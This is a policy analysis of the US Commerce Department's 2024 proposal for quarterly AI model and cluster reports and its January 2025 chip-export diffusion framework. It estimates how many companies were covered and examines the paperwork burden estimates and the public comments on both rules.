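BIS based its small-entity certification on this estimate. It wrote that all the companies above the thresholds were well resourced and that small entities do not typically have access to so much computing power.

The costs of computing clusters and training runs support BIS's conclusion about small businesses. Epoch AI estimated that Los Lunas cost $3.3 billion when it had 100,000 H100-equivalents, just below the 16-bit threshold. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of training with 10^23 operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so training with 10^26 operations would cost at least hundreds of millions at the same price per operation. Both sums are many times the $47 million revenue limit for a small business.

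But the size limits for small businesses measure revenue or employees, while BIS's explanation was about money and computing power. An AI start-up with $2 billion from investors, a hundred employees and almost no sales could still legally be a small business. One start-up, Inflection, reported training its Inflection-2 model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. BIS's notice defines a "small organization" as any independently owned nonprofit that does not dominate its field, whatever its budget, so a wealthy private university with a large cluster might qualify.

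These cases weaken the explanation more than the certification. One or two start-ups would probably not amount to a "substantial number", and a company that can pay for a 10^26-operation training run can also afford to complete the report. The certification would hold even if the number of companies were 30, provided few of them were small. BIS could have made it safer by exempting companies below a certain revenue from the detailed questions. California later did something similar in its AI law, SB 53. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that the law uses the 10^26 threshold but reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

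### Models above the threshold since 2024

BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow. This is hard to check for model developers because they seldom disclose how much computing power they use. WilmerHale noted in October 2025 that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26 operations, although it expected more to do so within a year.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10^25 operations. It put only two above 10^26. Its estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, draws on details of the training. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 that spans the threshold. Epoch AI gave no figure for several models from OpenAI and Google. It inferred some totals from models' test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against models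 with known totals.

The number was low partly because companies were using their computing power in other ways. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that developers were putting a lot of it into experiments to find the best training methods. Because the proposal's threshold applied to each training run separately, a company could have used far more than 10^26 operations on experiments in a year and had no run to report.

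The best guide to the number of models in 2026 is a projection that Epoch AI made in May 2025. It estimated that there would be about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The projection included models from every country and counted versions built on the same initial training run as one model.

The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, seven of them American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). At the same ratio, the 30 projected models would come from about 11 developers, six or seven of them American, and the 80 models in the highest scenario would come from about 29 developers, 17 of them American. The central estimate is well within BIS's range, and only the highest scenario exceeds it. This rough calculation assumes that the ratio of models to developers is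 the same above 10^26 as above a threshold ten times lower. If a few developers dominate above 10^26, the real number of companies could be smaller.

### Clusters above the threshold in 2026

Clusters are easier to count because satellites can photograph data centers and local governments publish building permits. Epoch AI uses both to estimate each site's size in H100-equivalents. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that this unit generally compares chips by their 8-bit speed. Most current training chips are about half as fast at 16-bit as at 8-bit, so 101,000 H100-equivalents reasonably approximates the 16-bit threshold.

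The table lists the largest tracked US site of each owner above that level. The figures for the five largest sites come from Epoch AI's current totals, and the others come from its June 2026 table and its later changelog.

| Owner | Largest US site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 16-bit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 14.6 |
| Oracle | Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 10.1 |
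| Amazon | New Carlisle | 818,000 | 8.1 |
| Meta | Prometheus | 770,000 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 7.6 |
| Google | Pryor (North) | 310,000 (May 2026) | 3.1 |
| Fluidstack | Lake Mariner | 293,000 (October 2026) | 2.9 |
| CoreWeave | Denton | 130,000 (March 2026) | 1.3 |

These eight owners are up from zero or two in September 2024, depending on the precision assumed. The choice of precision now matters much less, because lowering the threshold to about 50,500 H100-equivalents adds only a site in Virginia whose chips Epoch AI does not attribute to anyone. The number of sites has grown faster than the number of owners. By mid-June 2026, about two dozen US sites exceeded the 16-bit threshold, and Google had eight of them. Counting companies misses this growth, even though a company with eight reportable clusters would have had more to describe than a company with one.

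Some of the eight might not have had to report. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings that share an owner or operator as one data center whether or not a network joins them, while the proposal counted only machines with fast links between them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also says that about 80 percent of its estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch AI had overestimated computing power by that factor, CoreWeave's Denton site would fall below the threshold, but SpaceXAI and Oracle would still be above it.

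Other companies are probably missing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the dataset covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. The June table does not name the owners of several American sites. It also lists two more under construction for SoftBank, whose US subsidiaries might have had to report them as clusters in development.

The total must also include companies that train large models on other companies' clusters. OpenAI uses Oracle's Abilene site, which could complete a 10^26-operation run in about three days at 40 percent of its peak speed. Anthropic uses Amazon's and SpaceXAI's sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have very likely both crossed the model threshold by now, which brings the total to about ten, or 11 if SoftBank is included. BIS's upper limit of 15 may therefore still hold more than two years later, though gaps in the data mean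 the true number could be higher.

### Whether higher thresholds would have limited growth

BIS expected advances in AI to make more companies subject to the reporting requirements, but said the Secretary would update the thresholds, which "may limit" the increase. It gave no schedule or formula for these updates. The executive order required the Secretary to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", but did not specify that they should rise. BIS revised the conditions once, in the proposal itself, and left both the 10^26 and 10^20 figures unchanged.

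There was a good case for raising the thresholds. Rahman and colleagues had written in the post BIS cited that thresholds may need to rise to stay focused on the most capable models. Epoch AI later projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030 and warned that the figure could become hard to use as a regulatory threshold within a few years. But raising the threshold has a drawback, because a model does not become less dangerous when others overtake it. If 10^26 operations are enough to produce a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the government has a reason to keep asking about such models however many companies can train them.

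Keeping the thresholds up to date would also have taken repeated rulemaking. BIS proposed to write them into the regulation, so each change would ordinarily have required a new proposal and another round of public comment. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the cluster threshold had risen at the same rate from September 2024, it would have reached the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s at 16-bit precision by November 2026. Of the eight owners in the table, only SpaceXAI has a site that large.

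## The 5,000-hour estimate and what it left out

In the Federal Register notice, BIS gave one burden estimate for its proposed reporting survey, 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", and showed no calculation. BIS planned to collect the information under an approval it already held for surveys of the defense industrial base, OMB control number 0694-0119. It wrote that the extra hours required no change to that approval's totals.

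### The umbrella approval

BIS called the existing approval an "umbrella clearance". The usual name is a generic clearance, which covers a plan for a series of similar surveys instead of a single survey. Sunstein (2010) described the process in *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a memo he wrote as head of OIRA. The agency publishes the plan, takes public comments for 60 days and then for another 30, and gives OIRA a "burden cap", the most hours a year that all the surveys together may take. For up to three years after approval, the agency can send OIRA each new survey for a typically brief review. The public can see the survey in OIRA's docket before the agency uses it, but the agency does not have to take comments on it. If a survey does not fit the plan, OIRA can send it back or require the full process.

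The umbrella approval would therefore have let BIS skip two rounds of public comment on the AI survey's actual questions. The 30 days of comment on the proposed rule were only a partial substitute, because BIS had published the survey's topics but not its questions. Companies could say whether four reports a year were too many, but they could only guess how long each report would take.

In its 2022 application to renew the approval, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS said that separate approvals had taken considerable time and that the generic route got results to policy offices sooner. That is a reasonable argument for a survey on AI, where a question about model testing can go out of date within months.

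It is less clear that the AI survey fit the plan. Sunstein wrote that most generic clearances cover "voluntary, low-burden" and uncontroversial collections, and BIS's industrial surveys were already unusual in being mandatory. According to the 2022 application, most of these surveys ask about employment, finances, supply chains and production, on spreadsheets with drop-down menus and few open-ended questions. The AI survey would have asked companies every quarter how they test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* pointed out that the survey regulations had not included automatic reporting until then, and that no one had to respond until BIS issued a survey.

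BIS was right that the 5,000 hours fit under the cap. The 2022 application covers 308,000 hours a year (28,000 companies at an average of 11 hours each), and 5,000 hours is 1.6 percent of that. BIS also expected only 75 percent of the companies to respond, although the surveys are mandatory, so 77,000 of the approved hours would go unused.

But fitting under a cap this large is little indication of the burden on any one company. If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend about 30 times as long as the average company under the umbrella approval. The cap had also grown. A 2002 Federal Register notice put the same approval at 6,000 respondents and 24,000 hours, of which the AI survey would have taken up about a fifth. BIS received no public comments on the 2019 or 2022 renewals. When it sought another renewal in August 2025, its *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments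 of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025) still gave totals of 28,000 companies and 308,000 hours.

### Hours and dollars per company

BIS published only the 5,000-hour total, without the number of respondents or the hours per report behind it. It also estimated that zero to 15 companies would be covered, and dividing the total by any nonzero number in that range gives the implied hours per respondent.

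| Companies sharing the 5,000 hours | Hours each per year | Hours each per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 30 | 167 | 42 |

Split among 15 companies, the 5,000-hour estimate comes to about two weeks of one employee's time per company each quarter. BIS's range for the number of companies started at zero, in which case reporting would have taken no time at all.

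BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours for at most 15 companies, so if its count was right, it allowed at least 333 hours per company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comment, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), mistakenly treated 333 hours as a maximum. If BIS had five companies in mind, it was allowing 1,000 hours each. Because 5,000 does not divide evenly by 15, BIS either rounded the total or started from a different number of companies.

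The bottom rows of the table are not forecasts, because a thirtieth company would not reduce the work for the other 29. A proper estimate would rise with the number of companies. At 333 hours each, 30 companies would spend about 10,000 hours.

BIS did not give an hourly wage for converting the hours to dollars. In its 2022 application, it used $51.18, the hourly salary of a federal employee at GS-13, step 1. The table applies that rate and three higher ones, chosen for this report to allow for benefits, overhead and the pay of AI specialists and lawyers.

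| Hourly rate | All companies, per year | Each of 15 companies, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $51.18 | $255,900 | $17,060 |
| $100 | $500,000 | $33,300 |
| $200 | $1,000,000 | $66,700 |
| $400 | $2,000,000 | $133,300 |

The lowest rate is almost certainly too low for this work, since engineers who can explain a red-team test to the government earn far more than a mid-level civil servant. But the range is small next to the $200 million threshold that then applied to the most expensive class of rules. At $400 an hour, reaching that threshold would have taken 500,000 hours of reporting a year, a hundred times BIS's estimate, so BIS could have badly underestimated the hours without changing the rule's classification on the dollar test.

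### Costs and benefits missing from the notice

BIS did not divide the 5,000 hours among the quarterly notices, answering the questions, and the corrections and clarifications that could follow. It is also unclear whether the figure describes the first year, when companies would have had to set up their record-keeping, or a typical later year.

BIS also gave no dollar cost, though it already had a method for calculating one. In its 2022 application, it multiplied the expected hours by the wage rate to get $11.8 million a year for all the surveys covered. This cost is easy to miss in the shorter public notices. BIS's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (June 2025) listed the annual cost to the public as zero, next to 308,000 burden hours. That entry probably counts only expenses other than people's time, as the matching entry in the full application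 does.

The estimate also leaves out the government's costs. In 2022, BIS had estimated these at $1.38 million a year for the whole umbrella, which covered four employees, their overhead and three online survey portals from the Census Bureau at $290,948 each. One portal for the AI survey would have cost more than all the companies' time at BIS's wage rate. BIS would also have needed staff who could judge the answers, but the notice doesn't estimate how many.

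A leak could have done much more harm than any of this. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. It promised to treat submissions as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. The law binds officials but does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the files. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the proposal but warned that leaked answers would be a large security liability for data centers (MIRI 2024). It compared some of the algorithms that companies might describe in their answers to weapons designs.

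Even a small added risk of a leak could change the total cost. If a serious leak would do $1 billion of damage and the reports raised the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, as much as the entire paperwork burden at $200 an hour. Both inputs are invented, and the true added risk could be much smaller, since companies hold the same secrets on their own systems and attackers can steal them there instead.

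BIS did not compare alternatives either. It invited comments on the quarterly schedule and on other ways to get timely information, but it did not estimate what a yearly report would save or what the government would learn too late under yearly reporting. BIS noted that the executive order dictated much of the content, which partly explains the omission. But the order required information "on an ongoing basis", and BIS itself chose four reports a year.

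The notice is most specific about danger. BIS wanted the results of tests on whether a model could:

- make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- find flaws in software and develop ways to exploit them
- influence real or virtual events through software or tools
- copy or spread itself

BIS also warned that military products built on unreliable models could cause accidents that injure or kill people. It did not estimate the probability or dollar value of any of these harms, or how much quarterly reports would reduce them.

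That last estimate would have been the hardest to make. The value of a report depends on what officials do after reading it, since a report does not itself stop an attack. BIS mentioned investing in the industrial base, countering the dangerous abilities that companies found, and ensuring safeguards against theft or misuse. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the rule, conceded in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that reporting does not guarantee that companies will act responsibly. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that criticized the rule's design, agreed that the information would help the government understand the industry's strengths and vulnerabilities. Neither BIS nor MIRI, which wanted more reports, estimated their value.

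BIS had some reason to keep its analysis short. The rule was not in the costliest class, so BIS could give OIRA a short assessment, which may exist outside the notice. Spending heavily to analyze paperwork that would cost a million dollars would also make little sense. But BIS could have given a wage rate and a staffing estimate in one sentence each.

### The dispute over quarterly reports

Industry objected mainly to the quarterly reporting schedule. CCIA, a trade group for internet and technology companies, asked in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's follow-up questions. It argued that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule and would struggle to review so much material so fast. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the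 Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) also asked for semi-annual or annual reports. The Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports only.

BIS said a quarterly schedule would give the government timely information about the safety and security of large models and clusters, and would let companies plan around fixed dates. Companies could plan around any regular schedule, so the case for quarterly reports depends on timeliness.

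MIRI called the quarterly schedule generally appropriate and wrote that reporting less often than every six months would not be enough. It suggested tying the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs, and thought the interval might have to shrink as AI began to speed up AI research. The Center for AI Policy also supported quarterly notices.

Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months, so two notices a year would still have covered every planned training run. Runs that a company decided on between notices could have gone unreported for up to six months instead of three. Annual notices would have left half of each year uncovered, removing much of the advance warning the rule was supposed to provide.

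If every round of reporting took each company the same 83 hours, semi-annual reports would have saved the 15 companies a total of 2,500 hours a year, or $500,000 at $200 an hour. Annual reports would have saved 3,750 hours, or $750,000. Actual savings would probably have been smaller, because each report would have had more to cover. CCIA's request for 60 days to answer questions makes sense only on a slower schedule, because under quarterly reporting a company could still have been answering one round of questions a month before the next notice was due.

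All three industry groups also disputed the estimate itself. CCIA wrote that 333 hours per company "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA said that, in its members' experience, such reports take considerably longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave the most detail, listing the people who would have to contribute: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing power, along with the lawyers for each group.

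This plausibly explains how a large company could spend 83 hours on a report. If eight people each spend a day and a half on it, that alone takes 96 hours. But none of the three groups offered its own estimate, though their members probably included companies that had answered BIS's January 2024 survey and knew how long it took. BIS could have used the same evidence. It wrote in the 2022 application that its burden estimates drew on past surveys and feedback from respondents, but in the 2024 notice it did not say whether it had asked the companies it surveyed in January for feedback.

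The Center for AI Policy answered the cost objection by arguing that compliance costs are minimal next to the cost of developing large models or running clusters. Even the highest figure above, $133,300 per company, is about 0.1 percent of a $100 million training run, and a run above the reporting threshold would cost more than $100 million. If the true hours were ten times BIS's estimate, the share would still be about 1 percent. The comparison does not cover the time of scarce specialists, who might otherwise be testing the models they are reporting on.

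Some of the repeated work may have come from loose drafting. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to describe the same cluster again every quarter. BIS had written in its explanation of the rule that a company with no changes since its last report could say so, but the draft regulation offered a short confirmation only to companies with no reportable activity. Adding BIS's explanation to the regulation would have met the objection at no cost to the government.

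### Requests for more information

Several nonprofits and research groups wanted companies to report more than BIS had proposed, mostly because important events can happen between quarterly notices. MIRI suggested that a company tell BIS within about a week of unexpectedly deciding to train a model above the threshold. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted notice within five days of any major improvement with imminent implications for national defense. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS be able to request extra reports at any time.

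Other requests would have lengthened each report. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) argued in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that companies should submit raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide a rare result and a single biological attack could be catastrophic. Chaudhry also asked for anonymized profiles of the testers and a national registry of large groups of AI chips. Palisade wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter and to require forecasts of when dangerous capabilities would arrive. MIRI's list of possible questions runs to several pages and includes electricity use, customers below the reporting threshold, recently departed employees and emergency shutdown drills.

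A survey on that scale would almost certainly have taken more than 83 hours a quarter. BIS's draft rule allowed for one, because it required at least four topics and set no maximum. The 5,000-hour estimate was therefore for a questionnaire that BIS could later have made much longer.

SIIA had the opposite worry, that BIS would collect too much data to find the useful parts easily. It asked BIS to limit its questions to what national security required. Palisade's proposal for a short summary form that non-experts could read would have helped with this, but it would have added another document. The Center for AI Policy thought BIS would need enough resources and regular contact with the Defense Department's AI office, which are more government costs that the notice omits.

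### Secrecy, open-source models and the unseen questions

Both sides wanted BIS to have a safer way to receive the information. The draft rule told companies to email their quarterly notices and left the format of the detailed answers to later instructions. SIIA objected that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives no protection once an attacker is inside the inbox. It preferred a portal like the one CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses to collect software makers' security statements. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS already had a precedent, since it directed respondents in its other surveys to a Census Bureau portal.

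CCIA and the Chamber also wanted the reports exempted from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. SIIA asked only that BIS clarify whether it would exempt them. BIS's existing policy, stated in its 2022 application, was to use the Act's exemptions to protect survey answers. MIRI accepted that the data needed strong protection but argued that its sensitivity was no reason to collect less. It proposed three tiers of secrecy, with algorithms and the location of model weights in the highest.

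The Center for Data Innovation argued that contributors to open-source projects, who often work informally and across borders, were not equipped to track who owns and possesses a model, and that the reporting duty could discourage them from taking part. The reporting trigger weakens this objection, because a volunteer who improves a published model would have had to report only after using more than 10^26 operations. The objection is stronger for the question about possession of model weights, because a developer that has posted its weights online cannot know who holds them. The Center also wanted BIS to base the duty on a model's performance instead of on computing power. MIRI considered computing power an imperfect measure but the best one available. A performance test would also have added to the burden, since a company would have had to test a model to find out whether it had to report.

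CCIA asked BIS to write the standard questionnaire through an open consultation, and IAPS wanted many kinds of participants to help develop the reporting standards. The umbrella approval would have let BIS skip such consultation. The Defense Production Act would have required BIS to answer these comments in writing when it published a final rule, but BIS never published one.

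## The January 2025 diffusion framework and its paperwork estimates

The reporting proposal would have required a small group of companies to answer one recurring survey. The diffusion framework, which BIS published four months later, created many kinds of paperwork for buyers and sellers of AI chips around the world. Companies had to apply, certify, notify, report or keep records, depending on where the buyer had its headquarters and how many chips it wanted. BIS estimated that these requirements would add 800 submissions.

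### Licenses and country caps

The framework required a license to export an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, to any country. Since 2023, BIS had required licenses mainly for China and other countries of concern. The new requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to some weaker chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

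BIS then relaxed the requirement for some countries. Companies in 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could usually get chips under a license exception. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and for Macau. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, could receive licensed chips up to a cap. The rules depended on a company's headquarters as well as its location, so a Brazilian company's data center in Germany could not use the partner exception.

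The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap and deny them afterwards. It could double the cap for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff objected to giving India and the Solomon Islands the same cap and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

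The exporter had to file a separate license application for each capped country, state the total TPP of each item, and attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract. The buyer therefore had to commit to a purchase before knowing whether BIS would allow it, although the order could be conditional on approval. These licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four, so a seller supplying one customer over three years might have to apply three times. BIS also had to add up the purchase orders and publish each country's running total. The dashboard on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page gives February 10, 2025 as its last update.

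### Paperwork under the license exceptions

Most of the framework's license exceptions came with their own paperwork.

Under the exception for partner countries, the buyer had to sign a one-time certificate before the first shipment. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the partner group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to tell the buyer the chips' export classification and send a written notice with every shipment. The seller had to email the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative total of at least 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

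A second exception let any buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, that did not count toward its country's cap. For each sale, the buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to email BIS a copy within 30 days of the export. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached its yearly limit.

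This low-volume exception covered only direct sales, not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. If a university in Brazil ordered one eight-chip server directly from an American manufacturer, the sale required a certificate and an email. If the university bought the same server from a local reseller, someone would probably have had to apply for a license.

The exception for chip manufacturing required record-keeping but no routine filing. Private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive chips for development, production or storage. Companies had to track how many controlled items entered and left each facility and update the records at least every six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes this exception as an extension of a temporary license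 from October 2023 that had protected supply chains.

BIS also changed two older exceptions, which mostly cover less powerful chips and chips not meant for data centers. It extended one to all but the arms-embargoed countries, which reduced the need for licenses. The other, for sales to China and similar destinations, already required exporters to notify BIS 25 days in advance. Exporters now also had to report the chip's memory bandwidth, the buyer's approvals over the past year, and the size and users of any cluster the chips would join. BIS expected the extra information to speed up its reviews but did not estimate how long exporters would take to gather it.

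### Approved data centers

A company that wanted more chips than the caps allowed could apply to become a "validated end user", a status BIS had opened to data centers in October 2024. The framework split this program in two.

Universal approval was for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A single approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. National approval was open to companies from anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries, and each approval covered one country. Its limit rose from 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025 to 5.064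 billion in 2027.

BIS stated all these limits in TPP. The table converts them to H100s.

| TPP | H100 chips | What the figure governed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 200 | Advance notice to BIS of a low-volume shipment |
| 26.9 million | 1,700 | Each buyer's yearly limit under the low-volume exception |
| 253 million | 16,000 | Sending a partner-country buyer's certificate to BIS |
| 633 million | 40,000 | National approval, per company per country, first quarter of 2025 |
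| 790 million | 50,000 | Licensed chips per country, 2025 through 2027 |
| 5.064 billion | 320,000 | National approval, per company per country, 2027 |

The owner of the chips applied for approval. If a different company operated them, the operator needed approval too, so one data center could require two applications. Applicants for national approval had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

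Once approved, a data center company had to report its chip inventory to BIS by January 15 and July 15 each year under one part of the regulation, and submit a facility-by-facility count of its chips by February 1 and August 1 under another. Much of the same information was therefore due twice within 17 days, and BIS did not explain why. A company with universal approval also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries.

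The security conditions would probably have cost companies more than the reports. A data center had to meet the strictest level of the government's own cloud security standard and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. It had to vet staff and maintain either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Its core server areas could not have windows. Companies also had to assess how likely an attack was and how much damage it would do, in dollars or some other measure, though BIS published no such estimate for the framework itself.

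A growing company could have moved through several of these procedures in a year. Suppose BIS had enforced the framework and a Brazilian cloud company ordered 1,000 H100s from an American manufacturer in June 2025. The order would fit within the low-volume limit. The buyer would sign a certificate, and the manufacturer would notify BIS before shipping and send BIS the certificate afterwards. A second order of 1,000 chips in October would exceed the yearly limit, so the manufacturer would need a license, and the chips would count toward Brazil's limit of 50,000. If the company then planned a data center with 100,000 H100s for early 2026, it would need national approval, which by then would allow about 120,000. It might also have to wait for an agreement between the Brazilian and US governments.

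### Closed model weights

The framework also required a license to export a model's unpublished weights if training had used at least 10^26 operations. BIS would presume denial when the recipient was headquartered outside the partner group. The requirement also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

An exception covered much of American developers' ordinary business. A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could receive the weights anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if it stored them in a facility that met the security conditions. OpenAI, for instance, could have put a model in its own secure data center in Brazil without a license. This exception did not require the certificate that applied to chips.

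The framework required no license for published weights, or for a closed model less capable than the best published one, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. A developer could make that comparison itself or ask BIS to classify the model, and the result could change whenever someone released a stronger open model. BIS also told American cloud companies to be alert when a customer from outside the partner group wanted to train a model above the threshold. The company should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

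BIS had used the same 10^26 figure in the reporting proposal, but in the framework it gave no estimate of how many developers the control on weights would affect.

### The estimate of 800 submissions

The rule's economic analysis consists of five numbered paragraphs under the heading "Rulemaking Requirements". The second contains the paperwork estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to increase submissions by 800, which it said would fit within the totals OIRA had already approved. It did not state a period, but since those totals are annual, it presumably meant 800 a year. It listed four existing information collections:

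- applications through its online licensing system, at 29.6 minutes each
- license exceptions, at an average of 1.5 hours per submission
- five-year record retention, at less than one minute
- electronic export filings, at three minutes each

BIS did not divide the 800 submissions among these categories or give a total in hours. If every submission were a license application, the total would be

$$800 \times \frac{29.6}{60} \approx 395\ \text{hours}.$$

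All 800 would take 1,200 hours if they fell under license exceptions, but only 40 hours if they were export filings. Even at $400 an hour, the top rate applied above to the reporting proposal, 1,200 hours would cost $480,000.

The estimate looks low for a licensing system that covered the whole world. BIS added a note that license exceptions rarely require submissions, but the new low-volume exception required the seller to send BIS a certificate after each export. If a hundred countries each received two such shipments a month, the certificates alone would come to 2,400 a year, three times the number BIS estimated for the entire rule. The estimate of hours might be off by less, because emailing a signed certificate should take much less than an hour and a half.

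Data centers would have accounted for more of the 800 submissions. Fifty approvals with four reports a year each would produce 200, not counting applications or notices of new sites. None of the four collections' titles mentions validated end users. BIS may have counted their reports under one of the four or under another collection that it did not cite.

The figure of 800 could be defended in several ways. It could be a net increase, since BIS may have subtracted licenses that companies would no longer need once they had data center approval or could use a wider exception. Buyers might also have given up on orders that were likely to exceed a cap. And BIS had overestimated applications before, in the 2022 chip rule. But BIS gave no calculation showing whether any of these reasons explains the figure.

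BIS broke down its paperwork estimates by type of filing in the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. The 2025 rule was broader than either, but BIS gave only one overall estimate for it, which was less than half its 2022 forecast of 1,700.

BIS estimated 29.6 minutes per application, 12 seconds more than the 29.4 minutes in its earlier rules, although chip exporters now had to calculate TPP, attach a purchase order and apply separately for each capped country. The 29.6 minutes is a standard figure for the whole licensing system, so it may be accurate for the average application but much too low for chip applications.

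The estimate also leaves out information that companies must give each other. The Paperwork Reduction Act covers this information when the government requires it, as well as information sent to an agency. Examples include a partner-country buyer's certificate and the notice with each shipment. If BIS counted only what it would receive, it missed most of the partner exception's paperwork.

### Classification and public record

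The first of the five paragraphs repeats the general instruction to assess costs and benefits, mentions the importance of quantifying both, and labels the rule a "significant regulatory action". BIS gave no dollar figure for costs or benefits and did not say whether the rule belonged to the costliest class, for which the threshold was then $200 million a year.

The framework could have reached that amount by affecting relatively few chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Los Lunas data center, $3.3 billion for 100,000 H100-equivalents, works out to $33,000 each. At that price, $200 million pays for about 6,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of one country's three-year cap. If the rule had prevented that much construction in a year, or shifted it to foreign chips, the effect could have met the dollar test. Whether it would have met the test depends on how many sales the caps would have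 blocked, which BIS did not estimate.

BIS had some of the material for such an estimate. It wrote that it had set the limits for national approval after extensively analyzing the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters would grow over three years. The limits were meant to keep approved companies about 12 months behind the leading edge. BIS published the limits but not the forecasts behind them.

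The official record contains no separate analysis. The Federal Register entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule marks it as significant and lists 67 comments but no supporting documents in the docket. If BIS published the assessment it owed OIRA, it did so outside the rule and this docket.

The government's agenda of planned rules lists the same rulemaking number as "Other Significant", a category below the costliest class. But by that edition, the entry covered the plan to rescind the framework, so the category is weak evidence of how OIRA classified the original rule.

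BIS cited only section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to justify issuing the framework without advance notice and comment. In 2022, it had also cited the foreign affairs exemption. As with the earlier chip rules, it prepared no analysis of small firms.

BIS nevertheless asked for comments and allowed 120 days, four times as long as for the reporting proposal. It also delayed most compliance until the comment period closed, explaining that companies needed time to study the rule. In a separate notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) invited the public to an online briefing on January 15. The four-month delay in compliance weakens the argument from speed. BIS could still argue that a proposal would have let buyers stockpile chips, because the framework took legal effect on January 13 and exports counted toward the caps from that day.

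The Congressional Review Act of 1996, another possible source of economic information, requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For a "major" rule, generally one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, GAO reports to Congress on the agency's procedural steps, including any cost-benefit analysis. The statute sets that threshold, so Biden's increase in the executive order's threshold did not affect it.

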